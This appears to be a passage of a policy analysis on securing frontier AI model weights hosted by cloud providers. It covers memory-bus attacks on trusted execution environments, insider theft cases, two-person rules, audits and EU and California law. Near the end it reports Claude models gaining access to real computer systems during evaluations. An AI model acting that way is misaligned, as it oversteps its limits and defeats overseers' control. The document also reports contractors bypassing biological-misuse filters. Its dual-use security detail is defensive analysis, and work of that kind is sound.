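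### How the chip makers replied

On the day the TEE.fail attack became public, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

Intel took much the same position. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, it said that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and that it had explained this in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) added fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list of affected products but did not change the company's position.

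Intel offers a partial remedy in fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which have an integrity mode that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM that depend on manipulating memory addresses. But Intel lists both families as affected by TEE.fail, so a provider that uses this mode is still exposed to an attacker who only observes memory traffic.

A complete fix would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update (a software patch for the processor). The older version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel gave up this variation in its server chips to support a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic.

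Nvidia's position is less clear. In a paper from August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among the goals of Nvidia's confidential computing, with interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as examples. They excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". The paper leaves the protection of main memory to the processor makers, and both of them exclude attacks that use a cheap interposer on DDR memory. None of the three companies clearly takes responsibility for such attacks, although a customer could reasonably conclude from Nvidia's examples that its system covers them.

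The chip makers' position is defensible for the customers they had in mind. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs are designed for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. That suits a bank that trusts Amazon's guards but worries about flaws in Amazon's software. A developer that wants a zero-trust relationship with Amazon needs something else, because the chip makers assume the provider will stop the physical attack that Habryka expects it to carry out.

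### From the laboratory to a guarded data hall

The researchers owned their machines and could take as long as they liked, while a technician in a working data hall is much more constrained. Fitting a board under a memory module normally means shutting the server down, which wipes the weights from memory. When the server restarts, it must request the decryption key again, so a developer that runs its own KMS will see the interruption. A restart alone is weak evidence of tampering, but the developer could refuse to release the key until someone has inspected the machine.

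Some physical attacks are easier to hide than others. TEE.fail used a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that would look out of place in a server aisle. Battering RAM needs only a small board, which might fit inside the server's case. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff could carry out that attack "without leaving any trace". The server's own records probably wouldn't show it, but a camera could film someone opening the case, and a careful inspection should find the board.

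In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues recovered keys, which are tiny, and did not try to copy anything as large as model weights. Copying a terabyte of weights the same way would be much harder, because the equipment could watch only one of the machine's many memory channels at a time, and the weights spend most of their time in the GPU's memory. But a thief may not have to copy them that way. The researchers obtained Intel's attestation key by observing a single signing operation, and a forged attestation may then be enough to get the key that decrypts the whole weights file.

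TEE.fail also required control of the host's operating system, because the researchers had to direct what the processor did while they watched. Ordinary job boundaries therefore help more than the cost of the equipment suggests. A technician who can reach the memory slots usually has no system password, and an administrator who has the password may never see the machine, so either would need to recruit the other. Kasten's argument is a good one for both kinds of employee as long as the developer's KMS accepts only servers inside the guarded hall, since an attacker there has to find an accomplice, open a server, avoid the cameras and explain the outage.

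The laboratory results apply almost unchanged to a team assigned by an executive. The executive can choose people with both kinds of access, and they don't have to work in the data hall. The provider owns spare servers, servers awaiting repair and servers not yet in service. The team could take one of these to a private workshop, where it would have the same time and privacy as the university researchers. If the team installed the board before the server ever ran the model, the developer would not see any interruption.

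Habryka's claim about physical access therefore applies not only to ordinary servers but also to servers with the TEEs that were supposed to answer it, at least when they use the Intel and AMD processors the researchers tested. This also weakens his remedy, because the developer can't get a complete zero-trust relationship just by insisting on confidential computing. RAND's SL4 already accounted for this limitation by specifying a physically protected TEE.

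### Sensors and sealed racks

Hardware security modules have sensors that erase the stored keys when someone opens the casing. A server could have a simpler version, in which opening the lid cuts the power and sends an alarm. Wiping the memory protects the weights on that machine, but the alarm is at least as important because it signals the KMS not to trust the machine when it restarts.

A skilled team could probably defeat a tamper switch on a server's lid. Sensors that surround the processor and its memory would be harder to get past, but they would make the server harder to cool and repair. The provider would normally install either kind of sensor and receive its alarms. This works against a technician acting alone. To protect against the provider's executives, the alarm has to reach the developer directly, with a signature that the provider's staff cannot forge.

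Sealing the whole rack avoids some of these engineering problems. The developer or an outside inspector could put numbered seals on the doors, and nobody would open them without a representative of each company present. Data-centre hardware breaks often, and repairs would have to wait for a joint visit, but the delays would probably take little capacity offline. If 2% of the 5,000 servers needed hands-on repair each month and a joint team visited once a week, about 100 servers would each wait three and a half days on average. That would be 350 lost server-days out of 150,000, or roughly 0.2% of capacity. The staff, the travel and the need for the provider's consent at every site would be much larger burdens than the idle machines.

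Seals also have to go on before a dishonest team gets to the machine. If the provider installs the servers by itself and seals them afterwards, the seals won't reveal tampering that happened earlier. The inspector would need to see the open machines before sealing and know what the memory slots should look like.

### Proof of a machine's location

A sealed rack does not stop someone from forging an attestation on a server somewhere else. The KMS has to distinguish the machines in the rack from every other machine with a genuine chip, and standard attestation doesn't allow this because it identifies the processor and the code but not which building the server is in.

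In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) designed a way to add this information. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), which records what software the machine loaded at startup and can sign that record. In their design, the cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The customer asks the TEE and the TPM for a signed statement each, and checks that both describe the same machine. An attacker who forges the TEE's statement on a computer at home fails this check, because that computer has no TPM certified by the provider.

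Rezabek and colleagues built a working version on Google Cloud with Intel's TDX and reported little slowdown. The method would not yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks a feature needed for checking software loaded after startup, and they knew of no widely available hardware for Arm's equivalent.

The bigger limitation for model weights is that the method trusts the provider. The provider issues the certificates and guards the machines, and Rezabek and colleagues assume it will do both honestly because it would lose more in reputation and future business by attacking its own customers than it could gain. That is close to Karnofsky's view of cloud executives. If Karnofsky is right, proof of location is valuable because it keeps out criminals, foreign intelligence services and employees working on stolen hardware. But an executive who wants to steal the weights may be able to have a compromised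 server certified or install the interposer in a certified one.

Some alternatives depend less on the provider. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes that customers identify a GPU and its place on the network from timing measurements, without special hardware or a manufacturer's key. These measurements may show that a machine is in the wrong city, but probably not that someone has moved it to a workshop in the next building.

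A stricter method is to give the KMS a list of individual processors and have it refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend this and reported that several blockchain projects were adopting either such lists or location checks. *TEE Anchor* also proposes that an organisation vouch for particular machines. Intel noted that a server's owner can show during attestation which machines it controls, and advised customers to find out how well those machines are physically protected.

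Which attackers the list stops depends on who compiles it. A list from the provider excludes the second-hand server in the thief's home, but the provider's executives could add a machine to it. If the developer's own inspectors record each processor as it goes into a sealed rack, the thief has to attack one of those processors inside its rack, so the conditions in the data hall matter again. The provider would have to admit those inspectors to its buildings and let them watch its repairs, which Google might hesitate to do for a company whose models compete with its own.

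## How well do monitoring, vetting and two-person rules stop trusted insiders?

Hardware cannot yet keep the weights from a provider that controls the building, so the developer also depends on the provider to restrain its own staff. Kasten was fairly confident that a big cloud company could do this, but three well-documented thefts give some reason for doubt. Insiders took secrets from organisations with strong reasons to guard them, and the thefts went unnoticed for between ten months and two and a half years. Each man relied largely on access his job had given him.

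These cases are not a fair sample. They leave out most of the thefts that controls prevented, since those rarely reach a court, and this makes controls look worse than they are. They also leave out undiscovered thefts, which nobody can count, and this makes controls look better than they are. We therefore can't use the cases to estimate what share of dishonest employees a control stops, but they do show how particular controls failed. No cloud provider's employee is publicly known to have taken a customer's model weights.

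### An authorised user whom the monitoring missed

In the nearest case, a platform engineer at a cloud provider stole from his employer rather than from a customer. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*, the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models that ran on them. On 21 May 2022 he began copying files to a personal Google Cloud account.

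Google already had several of the controls that Anthropic lists. In the original indictment, the Justice Department described software that monitored and logged certain data transfers, a check on every device before it could join the corporate network, and two-factor login for all employees' work accounts. Google also logged transfers to file-sharing services and recorded when and where employees used their badges.

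Ding got past Google's monitoring with everyday software. He copied data from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. This set off no alarms, according to the prosecutors' account in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. Software that looks for known files or transfer routes can easily miss the same material in a new format.

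Google became alarmed only when the engineer uploaded more files in December 2023, about nineteen months after his first uploads, according to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*. Working out how much he had taken was also slow. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and eleven months later more than 1,000, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. At his trial they presented evidence that he had taken over two thousand pages. He was convicted in January 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

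Google uses a zero-trust architecture called BeyondCorp. Such architectures are good at confirming that a request comes from the right person on an approved device, and Ding's requests did. Tighter permissions might have reduced what he could collect, but someone who writes software for data centres has to read a lot of confidential material. A zero-trust relationship, in which hardware hides data from the people who run the machines, would not have helped either, because Ding needed to read these documents for his work.

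Google did at least notice the later uploads itself, and its logs may have helped prosecutors. But the conviction came more than three years after the first upload, and it does not retrieve the files.

### A manager who supervised the search for the thief

Peter Williams had much more power than Ding. He was a senior manager and eventually general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker, who agreed to pay him up to $4 million. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

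Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. This restricts network transfers more strictly than any egress limit, but Williams got around it by downloading code to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved the code to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent it to the buyer. These details come from Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which the journalist Kim Zetter based on court documents.

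Williams was also well placed to avoid detection. His "super user" access let him see all the activity, logs and data on the secure network, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. In October 2024, thirty months after he first approached the broker, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign dealer. Trenchant opened an investigation, and Williams oversaw the person who ran it.

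The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Trenchant later dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, who has denied taking anything. Williams sold another component in June 2025 and delivered it days before he met FBI agents. In July he told them how an insider would most likely take code without triggering the company's detection systems, describing the method he had used himself. He confessed in August, after the agents confronted him with their evidence.

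The Trenchant case is the closest public parallel to Habryka's executive. Williams was a manager with authority over the people looking for the thief, so the company's internal inquiry was no real check on him. Habryka feared the same problem at a cloud provider. But Williams acted alone and against his company's interests, whereas Habryka's executive would act for the company and need a team. The case is no evidence that a company would organise such a theft or that its staff would keep quiet about it.

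Williams also learned that a broker in South Korea was using code he had sold to the Russian broker, and he kept selling. Greenblatt had warned that a stolen model might spread well beyond the first thief, as these tools did. This counts against Karnofsky's view that a theft matters little when the thief has no interest in building weapons.

Zero-trust architecture would have been more useful against Williams than against Ding, because a general manager has little need to read every product's code and every log. Without that access, he would have had to ask a subordinate for the code. A zero-trust relationship could have hidden the code from whoever ran the servers, but it would have kept the code from Williams only if he could not get the keys, and he managed the people who held them.

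### What vetting could have caught

Williams looked like a safe hire on paper because he had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, in a section that evaluated security products for classified networks. The agency presumably vetted him carefully, but it would have found little because he committed his crimes more than a decade later.

Ding began copying files three years after Google hired him. Williams had worked for Trenchant or one of its predecessors since at least 2016 and first contacted the Russian broker in April 2022. A check at hiring could not have detected either theft, but later checks might have.

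Checks during employment would have had more evidence to examine. Around June 2022, within weeks of his first upload, Ding was secretly discussing a senior post at a technology company based in China. Williams's wife told the court that he had begun to change some years into the job, and he described depression and anxiety that started in early 2020. He spent more than $718,000 on holidays while he was stealing, but he earned over $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, which would have made his spending look less suspicious. The same spending by a data-centre technician would probably have raised questions.

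Financial checks reveal least about a provider's best-paid employees, who may also have the most authority over its controls. Many employees also have money worries or burnout and never steal anything. A vetting officer who had known about Williams's depression might reasonably have offered him help and left his access alone.

The threat of prison did not deter him either. He signed one of his contracts knowing that the FBI was investigating, and he finalised the purchase of a $1.5 million house just before meeting its agents. He may have thought he was safe because he was running the internal inquiry. Deterrence depends on how likely a thief thinks he is to be caught, and a senior insider may have good reason to think he won't be.

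### Two-person rules at the NSA

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The agency responded to his disclosures in June 2013 with 40 measures against insiders, which it called Secure-the-Net. One of them required two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

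Congress then asked for an independent check. Auditors chose seven measures they considered especially important for controlling privileged access and visited four sites in 2016. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which the government later declassified with heavy redactions.

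| Measure | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|
| Tiered levels of access for system administrators | Effective |
| A count of administrators, with unneeded privileges removed | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place |
| Technology to oversee privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
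| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

To assess the two-person rule, the auditors read policies and logs, interviewed managers and checked whether server racks were locked. They found that the sites followed consistent procedures for authorising entry to the server rooms, but that racks were unlocked at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The Department of Defense Inspector General also reported that the agency had no guidance on managing keys and did not supervise people and equipment inside the rooms closely enough.

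These gaps are serious for anyone worried about a technician physically probing a server. Requiring two people to enter helps only if the second person stays and watches. Locking the rack limits both of them to the machine they came to repair; otherwise they can reach every server in it.

The NSA's attempt to reduce the number of people allowed to carry data out also went badly. The agency could not say how many there had been before the theft, because its list had become corrupted. In early 2014 it made everyone reapply for permission. It compared the number of applications with an unsupported earlier estimate and declared that the number of people had fallen. The number of approved people rose steadily over the next twelve months. This permission covers carrying data out on a portable drive, which is how Williams later took code from Trenchant.

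The NSA told the auditors that it had moved quickly because the threat was urgent, that no tactic could eliminate the risk, and that its layered defences had reduced the risk significantly. This is close to Kasten's position and may well be right. The auditors agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk, but they checked only whether the measures were in place and did not assess how many thefts those measures would have stopped.

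Even so, the audit weakens Kasten's comparison with classified clouds. The NSA had just suffered an enormous theft and its director had set a deadline, yet three years later its two-person rule was still incomplete. A commercial provider would be introducing such a rule under much less pressure. The audit is ten years old, though, and covers four sites at a government agency that were not a statistical sample, so we can't infer from it that Amazon's classified data halls have unlocked racks.

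The NSA also told Congress that some measures were complete when auditors found they were only partly complete. A developer that asks its cloud provider for a list of controls could get a similarly optimistic answer from people who believe it.

Zero-trust architecture overlaps with several of the measures, including tiered privileges and stronger login, and would have reduced what one contractor could reach. A zero-trust relationship might have helped more against someone like Snowden, who had worked as a systems administrator, but it would not have protected documents he had permission to read.

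### Supervisors who cannot follow the work

Under a two-person rule, the second person also needs to understand what the first is doing. Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, when foreign engineers, including some in China, worked on cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineer explained what needed doing, and the escort entered the commands. This was a compensating control for cloud staff, since the engineers could not get access themselves.

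ProPublica reported in July 2025 that escorts often lacked the technical skill to judge whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work. No theft through the arrangement has become public, so it is evidence only that the control was weak. A provider could use better-trained escorts, but engineers who understand the hypervisor well enough to catch a disguised flaw are scarce and expensive.

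Prosecutors said that Ding asked a colleague to scan his badge at the office from time to time, so Google's records made it look as though he was there while he was in China. The colleague may have known nothing about the theft, but someone who does a coworker a favour like that without asking why would also make a poor second approver under a two-person rule.

An escort's ability to judge an engineer's commands matters less under zero trust, because there are fewer dangerous commands to catch if none can expose readable weights. Microsoft's escorts had to judge each command, and so would approvers at any provider where administrators can still read a server's memory.

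### A valid key in the wrong hands

Anthropic had an insider incident in 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a code that lets software send queries to a model) and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological misuse, according to The Next Web. Anthropic found out in April from an outside tip.

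It then contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The incident involved misuse of a model, but nobody took model weights or customer data or breached the core networks. An API key lets its holder query a model, but getting the weights would have meant defeating controls that the contractors apparently never touched.

The incident is still informative about monitoring, because a company can respond in 90 minutes only to something it knows about. Zero-trust architecture could have helped by checking each query against the contractor's device and assigned task, so that a valid key alone would not have been enough. A zero-trust relationship would not have helped, because an enclave that keeps weights secret still returns outputs to anyone whose query it accepts.

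Incomplete coverage is a recurring problem. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters. The NSA had similar trouble more than four years after Snowden. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) is a follow-up audit that is mostly redacted. Its legible recommendations include finding every desktop computer on the network, deciding how to monitor those with no activity monitoring, and regularly testing that the monitoring tool was running. The audit also found that random inspections at the agency's entrances and exits, which might catch someone with a hard drive, were fewer than before a later security programme began.

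The public knows about Anthropic's incident only because Anthropic disclosed it. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. A cloud provider that has published no insider incidents may have had none, or it may disclose less than Anthropic does.

### How long the insiders went unnoticed

The cases do provide rough detection times, counted here from the insider's first known step to the first sign that reached the organisation.

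| Insider | Time before the first sign | Where the sign came from | Kind of zero trust most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden at the NSA | About 10 months | Public disclosures | Both, in part |
| Ding at Google | About 19 months | Google noticed further uploads | Neither, beyond tighter permissions |
| Williams at Trenchant | About 30 months | The FBI | Architecture |
| Contractors at Anthropic | Several weeks | An outside tip | Architecture |

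In three of the four cases, the organisation first heard of the problem from outside. That proportion is partly a result of which cases become public, since a company that catches an employee early may dismiss him quietly. Still, several organisations with logs and security teams missed what was happening until someone else told them. Trenchant took another ten months after the FBI's warning to learn that the thief was its own general manager.

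These delays could give an insider time to copy out a model even if the developer limits how fast data can leave the network. At 100 kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte model would take 116 days to transfer, and the NSA took more than twice that long to learn of its losses. To make the transfer last thirty months, the period before Trenchant heard from the FBI, a developer would need a cap of about 13 kilobytes per second.

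That comparison is probably too pessimistic. A transfer that fills a network link for months is much easier to notice than scattered documents. At 3,000 characters a page, Ding's two thousand pages would be about six megabytes of text, which the same capped link could carry in a minute. Monitoring failed in his case, but the amount of data was too small for any reasonable egress limit to stop. Model weights are more than a hundred thousand times larger.

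The advantage disappears if the thief takes a decryption key, which would fit in a single line of Ding's notes. The thief would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights from the provider's storage. A stolen key might go unnoticed for roughly as long as stolen documents have, unless the key system limits who can use the key or logs each use for the developer to check.

### The cost of false alarms

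Monitoring tools should be judged by how often they flag honest people as well as by how quickly they detect theft, but the court papers and audits in these cases do not give the rate of false alarms. Researchers often test detection software on an artificial dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, in which a few of the simulated employees steal. Scores on that dataset are useful for comparing tools, but they are weak evidence of how a tool would perform among real engineers, whose legitimate work is often unusual.

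When few employees steal, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than genuine ones. Suppose a provider uses a tool to monitor 10,000 privileged employees, one of whom steals on 20 days of the year. The tool flags 90% of the days on which he steals, and flags each honest employee on one day in a thousand. Over the year it raises about 18 correct alarms and about 3,650 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 200 is genuine. In most years there may be no thief, and investigators would waste their time on every alarm they open.

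Investigators in that position will probably raise the threshold or spend less time on each alarm. Either response helps a patient thief. The provider can do better by watching a smaller group, which is easier for weights than for the secrets in these cases. Engineers at Google and Trenchant had to read confidential files every day, so reading one was not suspicious, but hardly anyone at a cloud provider needs to copy the memory of a server running a customer's model.

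If the provider legitimately needs to do that ten times a year, it can investigate every instance and report it to the customer. An alarm this narrow would have a good chance of catching an administrator, even one who had passed every background check. At Trenchant, Williams could see the logs and supervised the investigator, so the alarm has to go to someone the provider's executives cannot overrule, most obviously the developer.

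A technician with a probe would not trigger it. We also can't learn much about technicians from the thefts by Ding and Williams, because neither had to open a server to steal what he wanted. The most relevant evidence comes from the auditors who checked whether the NSA's server racks would open.

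## What evidence would show that the controls are equivalent

A cloud provider's controls can replace a zero-trust relationship, in which hardware keeps the weights unreadable to the provider's staff, only if they protect the weights from those staff about as well. Most of the public evidence concerns whether controls exist, and hardly any of it measures how often they stop someone. Defense Department auditors visited NSA sites and found unlocked server racks. There is no public record of a similar inspection of the commercial data halls where model weights are in use, so outsiders have to judge cloud providers mostly from documents.

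### What outsiders can check now

Large companies usually answer security questions with certificates. For SOC 2 Type 2, one of the most common, an auditor tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months, typically by sampling its records. The auditor might pick forty access requests and check that a second person approved each one. The audit doesn't include an attempted theft, and the company writes the description of its own controls. If that description doesn't mention people who open a server holding a customer's model, the auditor has no reason to test for them.

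In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had broadly aligned its weight-security programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards, and had extended them to cover risks specific to weights. The extension suggests that the standard frameworks don't cover weights well enough. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July, vendors that host the company's infrastructure must by contract keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These requirements presumably apply to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but all three already sell to banks and governments that ask for the same things.

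A design review goes deeper, and a good reviewer can find an administrative interface that the designers forgot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can find it difficult to verify a provider's limits on its own operators, and they cite a review of Amazon's Nitro System that the security firm NCC Group carried out for Amazon. But such a review covers a design at one date, and the provider may since have changed the design or deployed something slightly different.

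Some providers also give customers a log of their staff's actions. Google's Access Transparency records when its employees access a customer's content and why, and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox sends certain requests from support engineers to the customer for approval. These logs are valuable because they are continually updated, whereas an audit report covers a period that has ended. However, the provider's own software writes the logs, and a platform engineer may be able to change what it records. The logs will also miss a technician who attaches a probe to the hardware, because they only cover access through the approved tool.

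A developer that runs its own key management service has a log of key releases that the provider cannot edit, but that log would not show someone reading the weights from memory after a legitimate start.

Attestation depends least on the provider's honesty. The developer can require a new signed statement whenever a server requests the key to the weights. To forge one, the provider's staff would need the signing key or control over how the hardware takes its measurements. University researchers have extracted such a signing key from an Intel processor. A valid attestation also doesn't show who has physical access to the machine.

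The developer also reports on risk itself, but removes sensitive passages from the public version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. One permitted reason is a contractual obligation to a third party, so a cloud company may be able to keep its security arrangements out of the public version. Some omissions are clearly sensible. According to ai.rud.is, for example, Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted August report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. The public has to trust whoever read the full text to judge the omitted passages.

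That reader may be an outsider. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) notes that METR saw all the redacted text and gave its opinion of the redactions. Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review, with a published commentary, when a report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must have experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but doesn't need experience in data-centre security. The policy also provides for a third-party review of Anthropic's compliance about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

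| Evidence | Who produces it | Could the provider falsify it? | What period it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification audit | An auditor, largely from the audited company's records | Yes, by deceiving the auditor | A sample from past months |
| Commissioned design review | A consultant the provider hires | Yes, by building something different | One moment |
| Customer-visible access log | The provider's software | Yes | Continuous |
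| The developer's own KMS log | The developer | No, if the KMS is outside the provider's control | Continuous |
| Attestation | The security hardware | Only with a signing key or compromised hardware | The moment of each check |
| Redacted risk report | The developer | Indirectly, by misinforming the developer | A set date, with a look back |

No row combines continuous coverage with evidence about physical access. A developer could fill that gap with cameras and door sensors that send their data directly to the developer, if the provider allowed them.

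### What the law requires, and of whom

Regulators have begun to ask for some of this evidence. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) accept detailed duties as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by METR (2025), the security measures include encrypting weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them and guarding against insiders. They don't apply to a model that is inferior to one whose weights anyone can already download. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, adds that the code covers physical infrastructure as well as the models. The required strength of the measures depends on the "Security Goal" a company sets (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), so two signatories could comply with rather different levels of security.

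The code's definition of "insider threats" would have been useful in the argument between Habryka and Karnofsky. It covers hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources", and its examples include senior management and industrial spies who have infiltrated the organisation. Although the examples mostly describe an organisation's own people, the definition depends on access, so a developer would have trouble explaining why it excludes a cloud technician with access to the developer's servers.

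However, the developer has the duty to deal with that technician. In EU law, the "provider" of an AI model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, so a rule for model providers does not bind a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can have such duties for models they build themselves.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office, on request, a record of their security measures and the reasons for their choices. They must also report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, and later supply a root cause analysis. Under these rules, developers would disclose much more than they do in a public risk report, though mainly to a regulator. The five days start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement, which may take years if it depends on its cloud provider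 to notice a theft.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) reports that they must also describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". A cloud executive is surely one or the other, so the dispute about who counts as an insider doesn't matter here. Unreleased weights presumably include those of a model that customers can query but not download. But a developer can satisfy the requirement to describe its practices even if those practices are modest. It may also redact the framework to protect trade secrets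 or cybersecurity, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

A larger gap in the state's reporting rule is that theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. If a rival stole a copy and secretly used it for research, the developer apparently would not have to report the theft under that heading. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not it results in death or injury.

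Voluntary commitments by AI developers are a more promising source of evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see whether controls keep running, which a yearly audit cannot show. They could compare the KMS log with the list of servers that were supposed to start, or read the audit reports that cloud companies give their customers in confidence. But the pledges cover only two developers, and an evaluator at Anthropic has no right to enter an Amazon data hall. The essay was also mainly about the pace of AI development, so evaluators may spend little time on cloud hosting.

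None of these rules or pledges applies directly to the cloud provider, so the remaining option is the contract. Anthropic's policy requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That officer could insist on a right to inspect, at least where the provider wants the business enough to agree.

### An illustration: two approvers who share a boss

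Arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows what evidence a provider would need to support a claim that its two-person rule almost never fails.

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly accepts a thief's request with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, both accept it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 requests.

If a tenth of each approver's failures come from a shared cause, such as an executive's order, that cause makes both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Their other failures have a probability of 0.009 each, and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The probability that both fail is then about 0.0011, eleven times the earlier figure.

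More than 90% of the 0.0011 total comes from the shared cause, so adding a third approver under the same executive would lower it only to 0.0010. Replacing one of the two approvers with a developer employee could lower it much further, back towards 0.0001, because the provider's executive could no longer order both to agree.

Controls can fail from a shared cause without anyone being dishonest. In Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' biological-weapons filters, one setting disabled both the filters and their log. Habit can also be a shared cause. In February, Anthropic reported that when its coding tool asks employees to review a command, the review seems weak even against simple disguises, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless. Two approvers who see the same stream of harmless requests are likely to become careless together, and the estimate of 0.01 may be too optimistic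 for either of them.

A provider could measure these rates by sending its approvers fake requests. It would need about 300 fakes, all refused, to show with 95% confidence that one approver fails less than once in a hundred times. Showing the one-in-10,000 figure for the pair directly would take about 30,000. No provider is likely to run that many, so the claim depends on assuming that the two approvers fail independently. The provider can test that assumption with far fewer fake requests by putting an executive's name on some of them and checking whether more of those get through.

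### An illustration: nine years without a known theft

Providers can also point out that no theft of weights by their staff is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that their controls are equivalent to zero trust.

Suppose three providers have each hosted weights for three years, or nine provider-years in total, with no known theft. If thefts occur at random at an average rate of r per provider per year, the chance of seeing none in nine provider-years is e^(−9r), which is 5% when r is about 0.33. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates above roughly one theft per provider every three years, and a rate that high would be alarming.

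Even this limit holds only if someone would have noticed every theft. If people notice only half of them, the limit doubles to about 0.67 thefts a year, and if they notice one in ten, it rises to more than three.

The record also does little to settle the disagreement about cloud executives. If Habryka's estimate of a 6% annual chance of an attempt is right, there is an 83% chance of three years without one, so three such years are weak evidence against his estimate. Ruling it out at the same confidence would take about 48 years without an attempt, and by then neither the models nor the controls would resemble today's.

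Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how much a clean record depends on searching for incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a disclosure by OpenAI prompted the investigation in which the company found three incidents of Claude models gaining access to real computer systems during evaluations. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office mentions 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic had reviewed, and asks whether the company can affirm that those three incidents are the only ones. The incidents involved model behaviour, and nobody stole weights, but until July Anthropic could have sincerely said that it knew of no such incident.

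Anthropic had past transcripts to review. But a developer searching for past theft by its provider's staff would need the provider's door records, camera footage and maintenance logs, and the provider may have deleted most of them.

### A red team in each insider's job

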